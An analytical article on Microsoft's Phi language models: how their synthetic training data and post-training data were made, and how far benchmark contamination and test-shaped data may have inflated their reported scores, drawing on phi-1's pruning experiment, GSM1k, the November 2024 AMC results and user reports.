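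Phi-1.5, which trained on synthetic text, solved 40% of grade-school math problems by writing code, while the web-only model did no better than guessing. The synthetic text made no difference on HellaSwag, which Li and colleagues say arguably depends more on memorized knowledge. The web-only model was a fair comparison because its web text was better than average. That text was a filtered 15% of a larger collection, and the model scored 30.9 on MMLU, against 25.9 for Falcon-RW-1.3B, a model of the same size trained on the whole collection.

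Adding web text to the synthetic text improved coding most, raising the HumanEval score by 7.3 points. Part of that gain may come from longer training, since phi-1.5-web processed 300 billion tokens, twice as many as phi-1.5.

### How Microsoft built phi-4's data

By phi-4, Microsoft had expanded its synthetic data to 50 broad types, each with its own sequence of prompts. Abdin and colleagues report that most types rework a seed, which is an existing question or piece of text or code. To find seeds, the team selected web pages, books and code with educational potential, cut them into passages and scored each passage for factual and reasoning content.

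The team put questions from websites and forums through a majority vote. A model answered each question several times independently. The team dropped a question if all the answers agreed, because it was too easy, or if they had nothing in common, because it was too hard or ambiguous. For the remaining questions, the most common answer replaced the official one. This let the team use questions with no reliable solution, but if the model made the same mistake most of the time, that mistake became the official answer.

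A model then rewrote the seeds as exercises, discussions or structured reasoning. In some cases it looked for chains of deduction in a passage and turned each step into a question and answer. Abdin and colleagues report that training on such questions, if done correctly, can be far more effective than training on the original passage. The drafts also went through self-revision, in which a model criticises its own output and tries again. In their example, the model writes a multiple-choice question from a seed passage on stress and genetics. It then rates the draft poorly because readers can answer the question from the passage alone and the wrong options are unconvincing. The second draft brings in the hormone cortisol, but the model still judges it too easy for advanced undergraduates and plans a third.

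For code, the team used instruction reversal, in which a model wrote an instruction for an existing piece of code and the training example put the instruction before the code. A model then wrote new code from the instruction, and the team kept the pair only if the new code closely matched the original. The team also ran the synthetic code against tests. In another method, the team deleted a stretch of text or code and had the model work out what was missing, which gave an exercise with a known answer.

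The training data still depended on human writing. Abdin and colleagues found that small errors in a seed could badly damage the text a model derived from it, so they built their own tools to extract web pages without garbling equations, tables and code. They chose the pages with small classifiers trained on about a million ratings by language models, ten times as many as phi-1's filter used. Because this method favoured science and technology, they used a separate process to add good pages on subjects such as history, art and travel. They also collected tens of millions of questions and solutions written by people. In their ablations, experiments that change or remove one ingredient to measure its effect, human questions were substantially more effective than synthetic ones, though they print no figures for this. Many of the human questions lacked accurate solutions, so the team replaced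 those solutions with the answers a model gave most often.

The final mixture for pretraining was as follows.

| Source | Share of training tokens | Unique tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Web rewrites | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Filtered web | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Code, raw and synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Acquired sources, such as books and academic papers | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

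Web rewrites are web pages that a model has reworded. They are a kind of synthetic data, so models generated at least 55% of the tokens phi-4 was trained on. Web rewrites and the other synthetic data make up only about 18% of the unique tokens, so Microsoft repeated them many times during training. Microsoft trained phi-4 on 10 trillion tokens, drawn from about 3.3 trillion tokens of distinct text.

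### Why synthetic text might teach better

Abdin and colleagues give two reasons for using synthetic data, and they compare the effect of the first to "spoonfeeding". In human writing, the next token can be very hard to predict from the ones before it. A mathematician may work out an answer on scratch paper, then state it in the first line and prove it afterwards. A model trained on this text has to predict the answer before it has seen any of the work. Text written by another model avoids this problem, because that model had to produce every token from the preceding ones.

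A standard formula makes the argument more exact. A student model's average prediction error on a text splits into two parts:

L = H + D

H is the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have, and corresponds to the irreducible error L₀ in the scaling law. D measures how far the student's predictions fall short of perfect ones. When a teacher model wrote the text, a network of known size has already computed the perfect predictions, so a student of similar size can bring D close to zero. Human text might require a far larger network, because the predictor would need to redo work that the writer did but didn't write down.

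The argument does not fully cover phi-4's own data. The teacher wrote from prompts and seeds that the student may never see, and self-revised texts draw on earlier drafts and criticism that the final version leaves out. Such texts can contain leaps too, though probably smaller ones.

The other reason is style. Users talk to a model in questions and answers, which read little like web forum posts. Abdin and colleagues argue that if a fact occurs only in forum posts, the model will assign it a low probability in a chat. Rewriting the post as a chat answer makes the fact easier for the model to use. But benchmarks also consist mostly of questions and short answers, so training text in that style would raise scores even if it taught the model nothing new. None of the published experiments separates this effect from better reasoning.

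### Microsoft's ablations for phi-4

The team based its decision to make many passes over the mixture's synthetic text on an experiment with smaller runs. They took models that had finished a first phase of training, mostly on web text, and continued each size in two versions. Both versions processed the same number of tokens and used the same synthetic text, but one went over that text 4 times and the other 12 times, with new web text making up the rest. The 12-pass versions scored higher on MMLU, with no sign of overfitting. Abdin and colleagues reported only MMLU for this comparison, and the models had already seen a lot of web text, so more of it may have helped them less.

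Microsoft then trained two 13-billion-parameter models without any unmodified web text and compared them with phi-3-medium, which was trained on both web and synthetic data. One model was trained only on synthetic data, with more than 20 passes over each source. The other was trained on equal shares of synthetic data and web rewrites. The table gives their differences from phi-3-medium in points.

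| Test | Synthetic only | Synthetic and web rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| MBPP | +5.0 | +7.6 |
| MATH | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | +4.0 | +4.1 |
| GSM8K | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| MMLU | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| TriviaQA | −14.8 | −7.7 |

The gains in coding and mathematics over phi-3-medium could come from the lack of web text, the newer synthetic data, or both. The drop on TriviaQA probably came from the missing web text. Training on rewritten web pages halved that drop, which suggests that rewriting preserves many facts but loses others. Li's finding that each fact needs its own space in a model also suggests that practice in reasoning cannot replace facts the model has never seen.

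To choose the data mixture, the team trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each and varied how 75% of those tokens were divided among synthetic text, web text and web rewrites. Giving the whole 75% to synthetic text, rather than splitting it evenly, raised scores by 9.4 points on MATH, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro and 6.6 on MMLU. It lowered them by 6.3 points on TriviaQA and 4.9 on HumanEval, though the HumanEval drop is only eight problems. The MATH gain from tripling the synthetic share was about as large as pretrained phi-4's 8.9-point lead over phi-3-medium on that benchmark.

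The synthetic-heavy mixture had the best average across eight tests, 0.8 points above the one Microsoft chose. The team accepted the slightly lower score to recover some factual knowledge, and it found that the gap largely closed after post-training.

Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments. Microsoft has not released the datasets, and Gunasekar and colleagues left out some details of how they generated phi-1's data "for proprietary reasons". Abdin and colleagues describe the methods for phi-4 but print only a few sample transcripts. Microsoft also chose the tests, and its private benchmark, PhiBench, guided decisions about the data mixture, so phi-4's data suits the skills that its developers decided to measure.

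Every phi-4 ablation compares one Microsoft mixture with another. Even the "web" portion was filtered by classifiers trained on language models' ratings, and no run used the kind of data that rivals such as Qwen trained on. The ablations can therefore show that more synthetic text helped phi-4 in mathematics, but not how much of its lead over Qwen came from data. Replications by other groups, using data that anyone can inspect, would give better evidence on that question.

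### The data for phi-4's last stages

Post-training began with about 8 billion tokens of example answers. The team then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. Microsoft added its own method of making pairs, called pivotal token search. It takes a solution to a problem with a known answer, stops at various points, and has the model finish the solution many times from each point. A token is pivotal if the share of correct endings jumps or drops right after it. In one example, the chance of success started at 31%, and choosing the word "negative" made success likely. Each training pair consists of two possible next tokens, one that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it. The team made about 250,000 such pairs.

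In a second round, phi-4, GPT-4o and an earlier version of GPT-4 answered the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answers were better. This gave about 850,000 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Abdin and colleagues tested each round alone and both together.

| Test | Before DPO | Pivotal tokens only | GPT-4o as judge only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
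| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| ArenaHard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
| DROP | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| IFEval | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

The table is relevant to Microsoft's claim that phi-4 went beyond distillation. Before DPO, phi-4 was ahead of GPT-4o on MATH (77.1 to 74.6) but behind it on GPQA (47.3 to 50.6). DPO on pivotal-token data alone put it ahead on GPQA too, and that data is based on checked answers instead of a teacher's judgement. This makes the claim stronger for GPQA than it would be if GPT-4o had supplied all the preference data. ArenaHard improved most when GPT-4o was the judge. A GPT-4 model also grades that benchmark, so some of the gain may come from phi-4 learning to write the kind of answers that GPT-4 models rate highly.

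The post-training data also taught phi-4 to decline questions it couldn't answer reliably. GPT-4o wrote refusals to trivia questions that the pretrained model usually got wrong, and the team trained phi-4 to prefer them. Phi-4 then made up fewer answers, but it also scored lower on SimpleQA than the pretrained model, which partly explains its poor result on that benchmark.

### Phi-4-reasoning's borrowed reasoning traces

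*Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model openly distilled from OpenAI's o3-mini. For each of more than 1.4 million prompts, o3-mini wrote a long chain of reasoning and a final answer, producing 8.3 billion tokens in all, or about 6,000 per prompt. Microsoft then trained Phi-4 on 16 billion tokens of this material, roughly two passes through the data. That is less than 0.2% of the tokens in Phi-4's pretraining, yet Phi-4-reasoning and its "plus" version scored more than 50 points higher than Phi-4 on AIME 2025. Some of that improvement comes from the extra tokens the new models use on each answer.

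The team looked for "teachable" prompts, which phi-4 could not yet answer reliably but could learn to. Where a prompt had no verified solution, the team had a strong model answer it several times and treated the most common answer as correct. They then checked how often a weaker model, such as phi-4 itself, agreed with that answer, and kept the prompts where the weaker model did clearly worse. They also preferred prompts that needed many steps of reasoning over those that tested recall.

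A model rewrote some prompts to make their answers easy to check. For example, it turned a geometry problem that asked for a proof that a triangle is isosceles into one that gives two sides and asks for the third. In early runs, adding synthetic mathematics problems of this kind raised scores on the 2022 to 2024 AIME exams by 3 to 10%.

Changing the teacher also changed the results, a test that the phi-4 report does not include. The student did about as well with o3-mini at medium effort as with DeepSeek-R1. With o3-mini at high effort, it did consistently better but wrote longer answers, so the team doubled the length of text that phi-4 could handle. At least for reasoning traces, then, a student's ability depends on its teacher as well as on how carefully its developers choose the prompts.

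Abdin and colleagues also found gains of 30 to 60 points on planning and puzzle problems that the training data did not target. They take this as evidence that the model learned general reasoning skills and did not just memorize solutions to similar problems. The gains were smaller in biology and chemistry than in mathematics and physics.

According to *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025), Microsoft had larger reasoning models write worked solutions, threw out the wrong ones and tried those problems again. It used the results to train only an experimental model, not the released Phi-4-mini.

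Phi-4-reasoning-plus also went through a short stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward that depends on the result. The team used about 6,000 mathematics problems with eight attempts at each. A correct answer earned the full reward unless it ran past 25,600 tokens, and a wrong answer was penalized more if it was short, which encouraged the model to think longer when it was failing. After 90 training steps, the AIME score had risen by more than 10%, and further training brought no gains. The team chose the version from step 90 because it had the best score on AIME 2024, so a gain measured on the same exam would be somewhat inflated.

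## Were the scores inflated by test questions in the training data?

Leaked questions probably raised some of Phi's scores, but only by a few points. An outside team wrote new problems to match a well-known arithmetic test, and the six Phi models it tried scored an average of about three points lower on them. Phi-1's lead on HumanEval is more doubtful. Nearly all of that lead came from problems that resembled the model's training exercises, and it almost disappeared on 50 new problems. Phi-4's scores are easier to defend because it did well on mathematics contests that took place after Microsoft had collected its data.

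### Verbatim leaks, paraphrased leaks and test-shaped data

In a verbatim leak, test questions get into the training data word for word, and the model can recall the answers without working them out. Most benchmarks are public, and copies circulate on web pages, in code repositories and in uploaded datasets. Abdin and colleagues mention that variants of some test sets are available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and that the compilers of tests such as MMLU often took their questions from the web.

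A paraphrased leak is a test question that appears in the training data in different words. For example, one HumanEval problem is to find the two closest numbers in a list. Gunasekar and colleagues found that one of the exercises GPT-3.5 wrote for phi-1 is to find the two closest holes on a line. The solutions are essentially the same program with different variable names, so a model that has learned one can reproduce the other.

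Training data can also share a test's format and subject matter without repeating any of its questions, like practice exercises written in the style of an exam. This is not a leak, and the model does learn something from such data, but its score then overstates how well it will do on tasks that look different.

A model that memorized test questions, in their original wording or in paraphrase, will score lower on new questions of the same kind, so a new test can reveal the leak. The same test can't reveal whether a model trained on data that resembles the test, because that model's score will drop only when the format or task changes.

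Synthetic data can leak test questions in additional ways. GPT-3.5 may have been trained on HumanEval, and Gunasekar and colleagues raise the possibility that it tends to write functions similar to the benchmark's. Phi-4's data includes web pages that a model reworded. If one of those pages quoted a test question, the rewording would paraphrase it, and a filter that searches for matching words would be of little use unless it ran before the rewording.

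### Why paraphrases escape the usual filters

In *Catch me if you can!* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues deliberately trained a 13-billion-parameter model on benchmark questions that they had paraphrased or translated into another language. It scored 85.9 on MMLU and matched GPT-4 on HumanEval and GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics test. When they checked for contamination with OpenAI's method, they found none. Phi-4, a model of about the same size, scored 84.8 on MMLU. A small model's high score therefore doesn't show how the model got it, even when the developer reports a clean contamination check.

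Developers mostly check for test questions in training data in two ways. One is to look for n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, that a training text shares with a test question. The other is to use an existing model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for texts whose embeddings are close together. Yang and colleagues tried both on 200 pairs of MMLU questions. Half the pairs were a question and its paraphrase, and the other half were random. The n-gram check missed both paraphrases and translations. The embedding check also failed on translations, and it had trouble distinguishing a paraphrased high-school US history question from other questions in that subject.

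Their own method uses an embedding search to find the training items most similar to each test question, then uses GPT-4 to check whether any of them is a paraphrase. This was the most accurate of the methods they compared, but it takes more compute because a large model has to process several candidates for every test question.

With this method, Yang and colleagues found paraphrased test questions in several real training sets, including The Stack, which supplied much of phi-1's filtered code, and StarCoder's training data. StarCoder's developers had removed files that contained HumanEval's descriptions or solutions. Both models may still have seen paraphrases of HumanEval problems, so StarCoder can't be assumed to be an uncontaminated baseline for phi-1.

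A third was CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 synthetic examples that a GPT model wrote. CodeAlpaca matters more for Phi because it suggests that a teacher model can pass test questions on to a student model without anyone intending it. Yang and colleagues point to phi-1's exercises as another case, since Gunasekar and colleagues had themselves found some that match HumanEval problems in meaning but that an n-gram check misses.

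### Phi-1's exercises and HumanEval

Gunasekar and colleagues first ran the standard check, looking for runs of 13 words that appeared in both a HumanEval description and one of the exercises. Four HumanEval problems had such a match, but on inspection all four were false alarms. In the published example, two unrelated tasks use the same sentence to define the frequency of an integer.

Microsoft's researchers then went beyond the standard check by removing the exercises that resembled HumanEval problems, retraining phi-1 on the rest and testing it again. To find similar exercises, they compared embeddings of the code and also compared the code's structure, ignoring names and comments. The structural comparison gives a match rate, which is 1 when the structure is identical. They kept the embedding threshold fixed and tried four thresholds for the match rate. The highest (0.95) removed about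 42,500 of the 879,500 exercises, or 5%, and the lowest (0.8) removed 354,000, or 40%.

At the looser settings, the matches are no longer paraphrases in any ordinary sense. For example, a HumanEval problem that asks for all the prefixes of a word has a match rate of 0.9 with an exercise that increases each number in a list by the count of numbers after it, though the two share little besides a loop.

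The team also divided HumanEval's 164 problems into those with a close match among the original exercises and those without. The table converts the team's percentages into numbers of problems solved. The StarCoder column is for a version with extra prompting, which solves 41.5% of HumanEval, while the plain model solves 33.6%.

| Match threshold | HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained on pruned data | StarCoder, prompted |
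|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 71 with a close match | 58 | 53 | 41 |
| 0.95 | 93 without | 25 | 30 | 27 |
| 0.9 | 93 with a close match | 59 | 48 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 71 without | 24 | 26 | 23 |
| 0.85 | 106 with a close match | 66 | 56 | 50 |
| 0.85 | 58 without | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 116 with a close match | 69 | 61 | 53 |
| 0.8 | 48 without | 14 | 13 | 15 |

Gunasekar and colleagues conclude that contamination, even loosely defined, did not cause phi-1's gains. Their best evidence is that phi-1 still solved 83 problems, exactly as many as before, at the first threshold, which removed the 42,500 closest exercises. The loosest threshold removed 40% of the exercises, and phi-1's score fell from 50.6% to 45.1% (74 problems). Some of that drop must be due to having less practice material, and the score was still 16 points higher than that of phi-1-base, which had not been trained on the exercises.

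Phi-1's lead over StarCoder looks weaker when the problems are split into matched and unmatched groups. At the 0.95 threshold, the original phi-1 solved 81.7% of the matched problems and StarCoder 57.7%. On the other 93 problems, phi-1 solved 26.9% and StarCoder 29.0%, so phi-1's overall lead of 15 problems came entirely from the matched group. After pruning and retraining, phi-1 solved 74.6% of the matched problems and 32.3% of the others, and 12 of the 15 problems in its lead still came from the matched group. At the loosest threshold, the lead shrank to six problems, less than four percentage points. Gunasekar and colleagues call the margin that remained after heavy pruning large, which is hard to accept for six problems out of 164.

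One innocent explanation for part of this is that matched problems are easier. StarCoder, which was not trained on phi-1's exercises, solved matched problems at twice the rate of the others. GPT-3.5 presumably tends to write exercises about common tasks, which any code model handles best. Phi-1 may have become very good at short, common functions while remaining too small to write unusual ones. If so, its HumanEval score reflects real but narrow skill, as expected from training on exercises that resemble the test.

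A score near 30% on 93 problems has a standard error of almost five points, so the table's scores of 26.9%, 29.0% and 32.3% are statistically indistinguishable. The rise in unmatched problems solved, from 25 to 30 after pruning, is probably noise. Phi-1's original 24-point lead on matched problems is about three standard errors, which is too large to be noise.

The experiment also pruned only the exercises. It did not change the 7 billion tokens of web code and textbooks on which phi-1 first trained, so any paraphrases of test questions there remained.

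### Fifty new programming problems

Gunasekar and colleagues ran a second test that avoids this difficulty. Coworkers who had not seen the exercises or the final model wrote 50 new problems in HumanEval's format, with instructions to make them unlike anything in real code or textbooks. One problem was to write a function that sorts two lists, joins them, squares the entries in even positions, drops those below a threshold and removes duplicates. GPT-4 graded each answer for how well it followed the intended logic, so a nearly correct program earned partial credit.

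| Model | HumanEval | Grade on the new problems (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono-16.1B | 29.3% | 0.38 |
| phi-1-base | 29% | 0.37 |
| StarCoder | 33.6% | 0.51 |
| phi-1-small | 45% | 0.45 |
| phi-1 | 50.6% | 0.52 |

On the new problems, phi-1's 17-point HumanEval lead over StarCoder became a lead of 0.01, and phi-1-small, which was 11 points ahead of StarCoder on HumanEval, fell behind it. These results don't fit the paper's statements that phi-1 again scored significantly higher than StarCoder and that the new problems rank the models as HumanEval does.

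HumanEval may have understated StarCoder's ability as well as overstated phi-1's, which could explain part of the discrepancy. The benchmark gives no credit for an almost correct function, and StarCoder never trained on exercises in HumanEval's format. Better prompting alone raised StarCoder's score by about seven points. Either way, much of phi-1's lead came from training on the kind of answer that HumanEval rewards.

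Two other results in the table favour Microsoft. The exercises raised the grade from 0.37 to 0.52 on problems that phi-1 could not have seen, so they taught it more than a set of answers. Phi-1-base also matched CodeGen-Mono on the new problems, as it had on HumanEval, with about 1/140 of the training compute, and neither model had trained on the exercises. This is the best evidence that the early compute gap was real, even if the gap between phi-1 and StarCoder was partly due to the benchmark.

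### The dispute over phi-1.5

In September 2023, soon after phi-1.5 appeared, the researcher Susan Zhang argued on Twitter that the model might have trained on benchmark questions. She posted math problems that phi-1.5 solved when they were laid out as in the benchmark but got wrong when the layout changed slightly. She took this as a sign of memorization and called on Microsoft to release the training data so that others could check. Members of the Phi team responded, but Microsoft did not release the data.

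Sensitivity to layout is weak evidence of a leak, because the phi-1 paper had already described a similar weakness that can be explained without one. Phi-1 wrote a neural network with three layers when asked, but failed when the same prompt asked for four. It succeeded again when the prompt began with a line that loads the relevant software library. Grammatical mistakes in a prompt also lowered its performance considerably. Gunasekar and colleagues attributed these weaknesses to the uniform style of the training data and the short prompts in the exercises. A model that has learned arithmetic from thousands of problems in one layout might well fail when the layout changes, even if none of those problems came from a test.

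Zhang's experiment changed only the layout of the questions. To detect memorized questions, a tester has to change the questions themselves and keep the layout the same.

Phi-1.5's scores could have been inflated even without leaked questions. Li and colleagues generated its synthetic text from 20,000 topics, which they did not publish. Common-sense and school-knowledge benchmarks cover a limited range of topics, so a team that knows these benchmarks can pick overlapping topics, perhaps without meaning to. The teacher model will then write text about the material being tested. Microsoft recommended question-and-answer, chat or code prompts for phi-1.5 because of the nature of its training data, which suggests that the data contained a good deal of text in those forms. Web-trained models of the same size had no such preparation for question-and-answer tests.

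There is no evidence that the Phi team chose topics with the tests in mind. But n-gram checks could not detect this, and neither could new questions from the same benchmark, since the model would answer those well too. Outsiders would need the list of topics to check.

### GSM1k, a replica of a public arithmetic test

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that kept the layout of GSM8K but changed the questions. The company Scale AI commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the benchmark. The problems were written by people, who were forbidden to use language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems of the same difficulty, measured by the number of steps in the solution, and wrote a new one with the same number of steps.

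A replica is only useful if it is as hard as the original, because a harder one would produce a drop that looks like a leak. The team took several precautions:

- A second group solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team threw out those on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this stage and 1,375 passed a further quality audit.
- The team then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, since language models find large numbers harder. This left 1,205.
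- Nineteen people who had not written any of the problems tried to spot the new one among four originals. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for pure guessing.
- Fourteen others solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models too old to have trained on GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets.

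If anything, the new problems are slightly easier, so a drop in a model's score slightly understates how far it had adapted to GSM8K.

Zhang and colleagues tested each model with two kinds of prompt. The standard prompt contains five worked examples from GSM8K's training set, while the alternative contains eight from elsewhere and asks for the answer in a slightly different form. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by six Phi models and three others.

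| Model | GSM8K, standard prompt | GSM1k, standard prompt | GSM8K, alternative prompt | GSM1k, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 32.4 | 27.4 | 32.1 | 27.1 |
| phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 55.2 | 51.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini (4K) | 78.8 | 74.8 | 80.7 | 80.0 |
| Phi-3 Mini (128K) | 75.7 | 74.6 | 81.8 | 78.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium (4K) | 87.4 | 85.4 | 90.1 | 88.3 |
| Phi-3 Medium (128K) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 87.0 | 87.6 |
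| Llama 2 70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 57.2 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.8 | 54.7 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 91.3 | 92.5 |

(4K and 128K are versions that accept shorter and longer inputs.)

Phi-2 lost about six points with the standard prompt, one of the largest drops in the study, and about three with the alternative. Phi-1.5 lost five points with both, about a sixth of its original score of 32%, which gives some support to Susan Zhang's suspicion. The Phi-3 models lost less, and their drops varied so much between prompts that no single figure is reliable. Phi-3 Medium (128K), for example, lost 4.4 points with one prompt and gained slightly with the other. The standard error of each change is one to two points, depending on the score.

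Zhang and colleagues describe the Phi and Mistral families as systematically overfit, meaning that almost every model in them does better on the public test than on the new one. This pattern is hard to dismiss for Phi, which did so in 11 of 12 comparisons. But small models in general did worse on the new problems. Six base models from other companies, with 2 to 13 billion parameters (two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma), lost about two points on average over both prompts, compared with about three for Phi. Only about one point of the drop is therefore specific to Phi. This rough comparison suggests that contamination was common among small models and not specific to Microsoft's method.

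To test whether memorization caused the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigns to the exact text of GSM8K's test questions. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on. Models with larger drops tended to assign higher probabilities to the questions, with a rank correlation of 0.36. This is consistent with some models having trained on the exact test questions, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Mixtral 8x22B and its instruction-trained version had the lowest and the highest probabilities of all, yet they overfit to a similar degree. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although their developers report that the training data included a few GSM8K questions.

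Zhang and colleagues suggest two indirect ways that scores can become inflated. Developers may collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or they may use benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release. The second may have helped phi-1, because Gunasekar and colleagues saved the model every 1,000 steps during the final stage of training and kept the best version. If they judged the versions by HumanEval, that choice alone would have raised the reported score a little.

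GSM1k also shows that overfit models can reason. Phi-2 solved half of a set of problems it could not have seen, close to the 54.4% solved by Llama 2 70B, which has about 26 times as many parameters. The strongest models, such as GPT-4o, did no worse on the new problems. Zhang and colleagues lean towards thinking that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, so it no longer matters whether it has seen some of them. Mistral Large's results support this, since it was the only model in its family without signs of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

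### Phi-4 and the contests of November 2024

Zhang and colleagues finished testing in July 2024, five months before Microsoft released phi-4, so their results don't cover it. They promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, which limits its value as a fresh test for later models. The main evidence on phi-4 comes from Microsoft.

Abdin and colleagues report that they improved decontamination over earlier Phi models. Their filter compares each training text with 20 benchmarks, including MMLU, GPQA, MATH, GSM8K and HumanEval. It first looks for any 13-word run that the text shares with a test question, leaving aside common phrases such as the standard wording of multiple-choice options. If it finds none, it counts shared 7-word runs and computes

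r = s / min(n₁, n₂)

where s is the number of shared runs, n₁ the number in the training text and n₂ the number in the test question. Dividing by the smaller number means that a short question inside a long document still gives a high r. The filter marks texts above a set threshold as contaminated.

In one published match between a training problem and a test question, the average weight of a boat's crew rises by 1.8 kg when a new man replaces an oarsman who weighs 53 kg. The training problem gives the new man's weight and asks for the number of oarsmen, while the test question gives the number of oarsmen and asks for the new man's weight. The filter caught the pair because the two share most of their wording. It would miss the same problem rewritten about a van and its passengers. Abdin and colleagues concede that such methods do not catch rephrasing, which leaves "some uncertainty about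 the true extent of generalization".

The list of filtered benchmarks is a small piece of evidence that leaks don't explain phi-4's scores. If they did, its best results should have come from tests that Microsoft did not filter out of the training data. Instead, they came from filtered tests such as GPQA and MATH, while none of the three tests on which phi-4 trails Qwen 2.5 14B (SimpleQA, DROP and IFEval) is on the list. Paraphrased leaks could still have raised the scores on filtered tests, but verbatim ones probably did not.

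To test the models on questions that could not have been in their training data, Microsoft's team used the November 2024 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC 10 and AMC 12), the first step towards the US mathematics olympiad. The questions became public on or after 6 November. By then Microsoft had collected all of phi-4's training data, and the rival models had been released. The exam's four versions contain 78 distinct questions. Each version has 25 questions and a maximum score of 150. A correct answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing, so random guessing averages 30.

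Phi-4's average was above 89, or about 15 correct answers out of 25. It beat models of its own size and also larger ones from the leading laboratories. QwQ, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, averaged 124.5, but it has more than twice as many parameters and used four times as many tokens.

Microsoft tested for this carefully. The team chose the training settings before running the test and disclosed one exception, that it had seen the scores of two other candidate models before choosing the final one. All three candidates scored above 89, so the choice can have made little difference. But the report's error bars cover only the variation between repeated runs on the same questions, not the uncertainty from having just 78 questions. With about 60% correct, a different set of contest problems could easily move the score by eight points in either direction. Past AMC problems are also public,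 so a model can be trained on them. The test therefore rules out leaked questions as the source of phi-4's competition mathematics performance, but not training data that resembles the test.

Microsoft's report includes no comparable fresh version of GPQA, the benchmark where phi-4 has its largest lead over Qwen. GPQA's designers wanted original questions that did not appear on the web. This guards against training data that happens to contain a question's source, but GPQA itself has been public since November 2023.

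PhiBench, Microsoft's internal benchmark, is more informative here because the team wrote the questions and checked that they were not in the pretraining data. Phi-4 scored 56.2 on it and Qwen 2.5 14B scored 49.8. That 6.4-point lead is slightly larger than phi-4's median lead of 4.8 across all the tests in the report. But GPT-4o, phi-4's teacher, scored 72.4, 16 points higher than phi-4, although phi-4 beats it on GPQA and MATH. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model, which phi-4 narrowly beats on MATH, was 8 points ahead of phi-4. The team used PhiBench to tune phi-4's data, which should favour phi-4 over outside models, so the gap to GPT-4o is stronger evidence that phi-4 surpassed its teacher only on particular kinds of test question.

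### How many points leakage explains

In the pruning experiment, removing exercises that resembled HumanEval problems lowered phi-1's score by 0 to 5.5 points, and some of any loss came from having fewer exercises to train on. Paraphrased leaks in the exercises therefore explain perhaps five points at most of phi-1's 17-point lead over plain StarCoder. Exercises in the same form as the test questions explain much more, because they taught phi-1 the kind of answer the benchmark expects. The phi-1 experiments cannot measure the effect of leaks in the pretraining data.

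On grade-school arithmetic, the inflation ranges from nothing to six points and averages about three, and other small models show most of the same inflation. Its effect on the compute anomaly is easier to see by interpolating, as before, the size of Llama 2 that would match phi-2. On the public GSM8K questions, that size is about 62 billion parameters with the alternative prompt and just over 70 billion with the standard one. On the new questions, it is about 49 and 56 billion. Contamination and other overfitting thus account for roughly a fifth of phi-2's apparent size on the public questions. On the new questions, phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, still performed like a Llama 2 about 18 to 21 times as large.

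The same correction would matter more for phi-4, because its lead over similar-sized models is smaller. Subtracting three points from phi-4's score and none from Qwen 2.5 14B's would remove most of a typical 4.8-point lead, although Qwen's score probably needs some correction too. The same subtraction would leave most of the 13-point lead on GPQA. To explain that lead, leaked test questions would have to add about twice as many points as the largest drop that GSM1k found in a Phi model.

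## Why do users report weaker performance than the benchmarks suggest?

Leaked questions explain only a few points of Phi's scores, but many users describe a larger gap between the benchmarks and their own experience. Most of that gap arises because the benchmarks test what Phi models do best, which is mathematics, science questions and short programs. Users also want facts, conversation and answers in an exact format, and at some of these the models are average for their size or worse.

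### What users said

In April 2024, several commenters on varunvummadi's Hacker News thread *Phi-3 Technical Report* warned others not to trust Phi-3's scores because phi-2 had disappointed them. One had evaluated 20 models and ranked phi-2's answers lowest, though it was also the smallest model tested. Another could not get phi-2 to match its benchmark scores, even on tasks other than chat, and suspected that Microsoft had tuned it for the types of task in the benchmarks without training it on the actual questions. A third replied that the scores were real and that phi-2 chatted badly because it was a base model that had not been trained for conversation. Early reports on Phi-3 were mixed. One user saw it invent facts as soon as questions moved beyond common topics, while another, who had been disappointed by two earlier Phi models, found the first tests promising.

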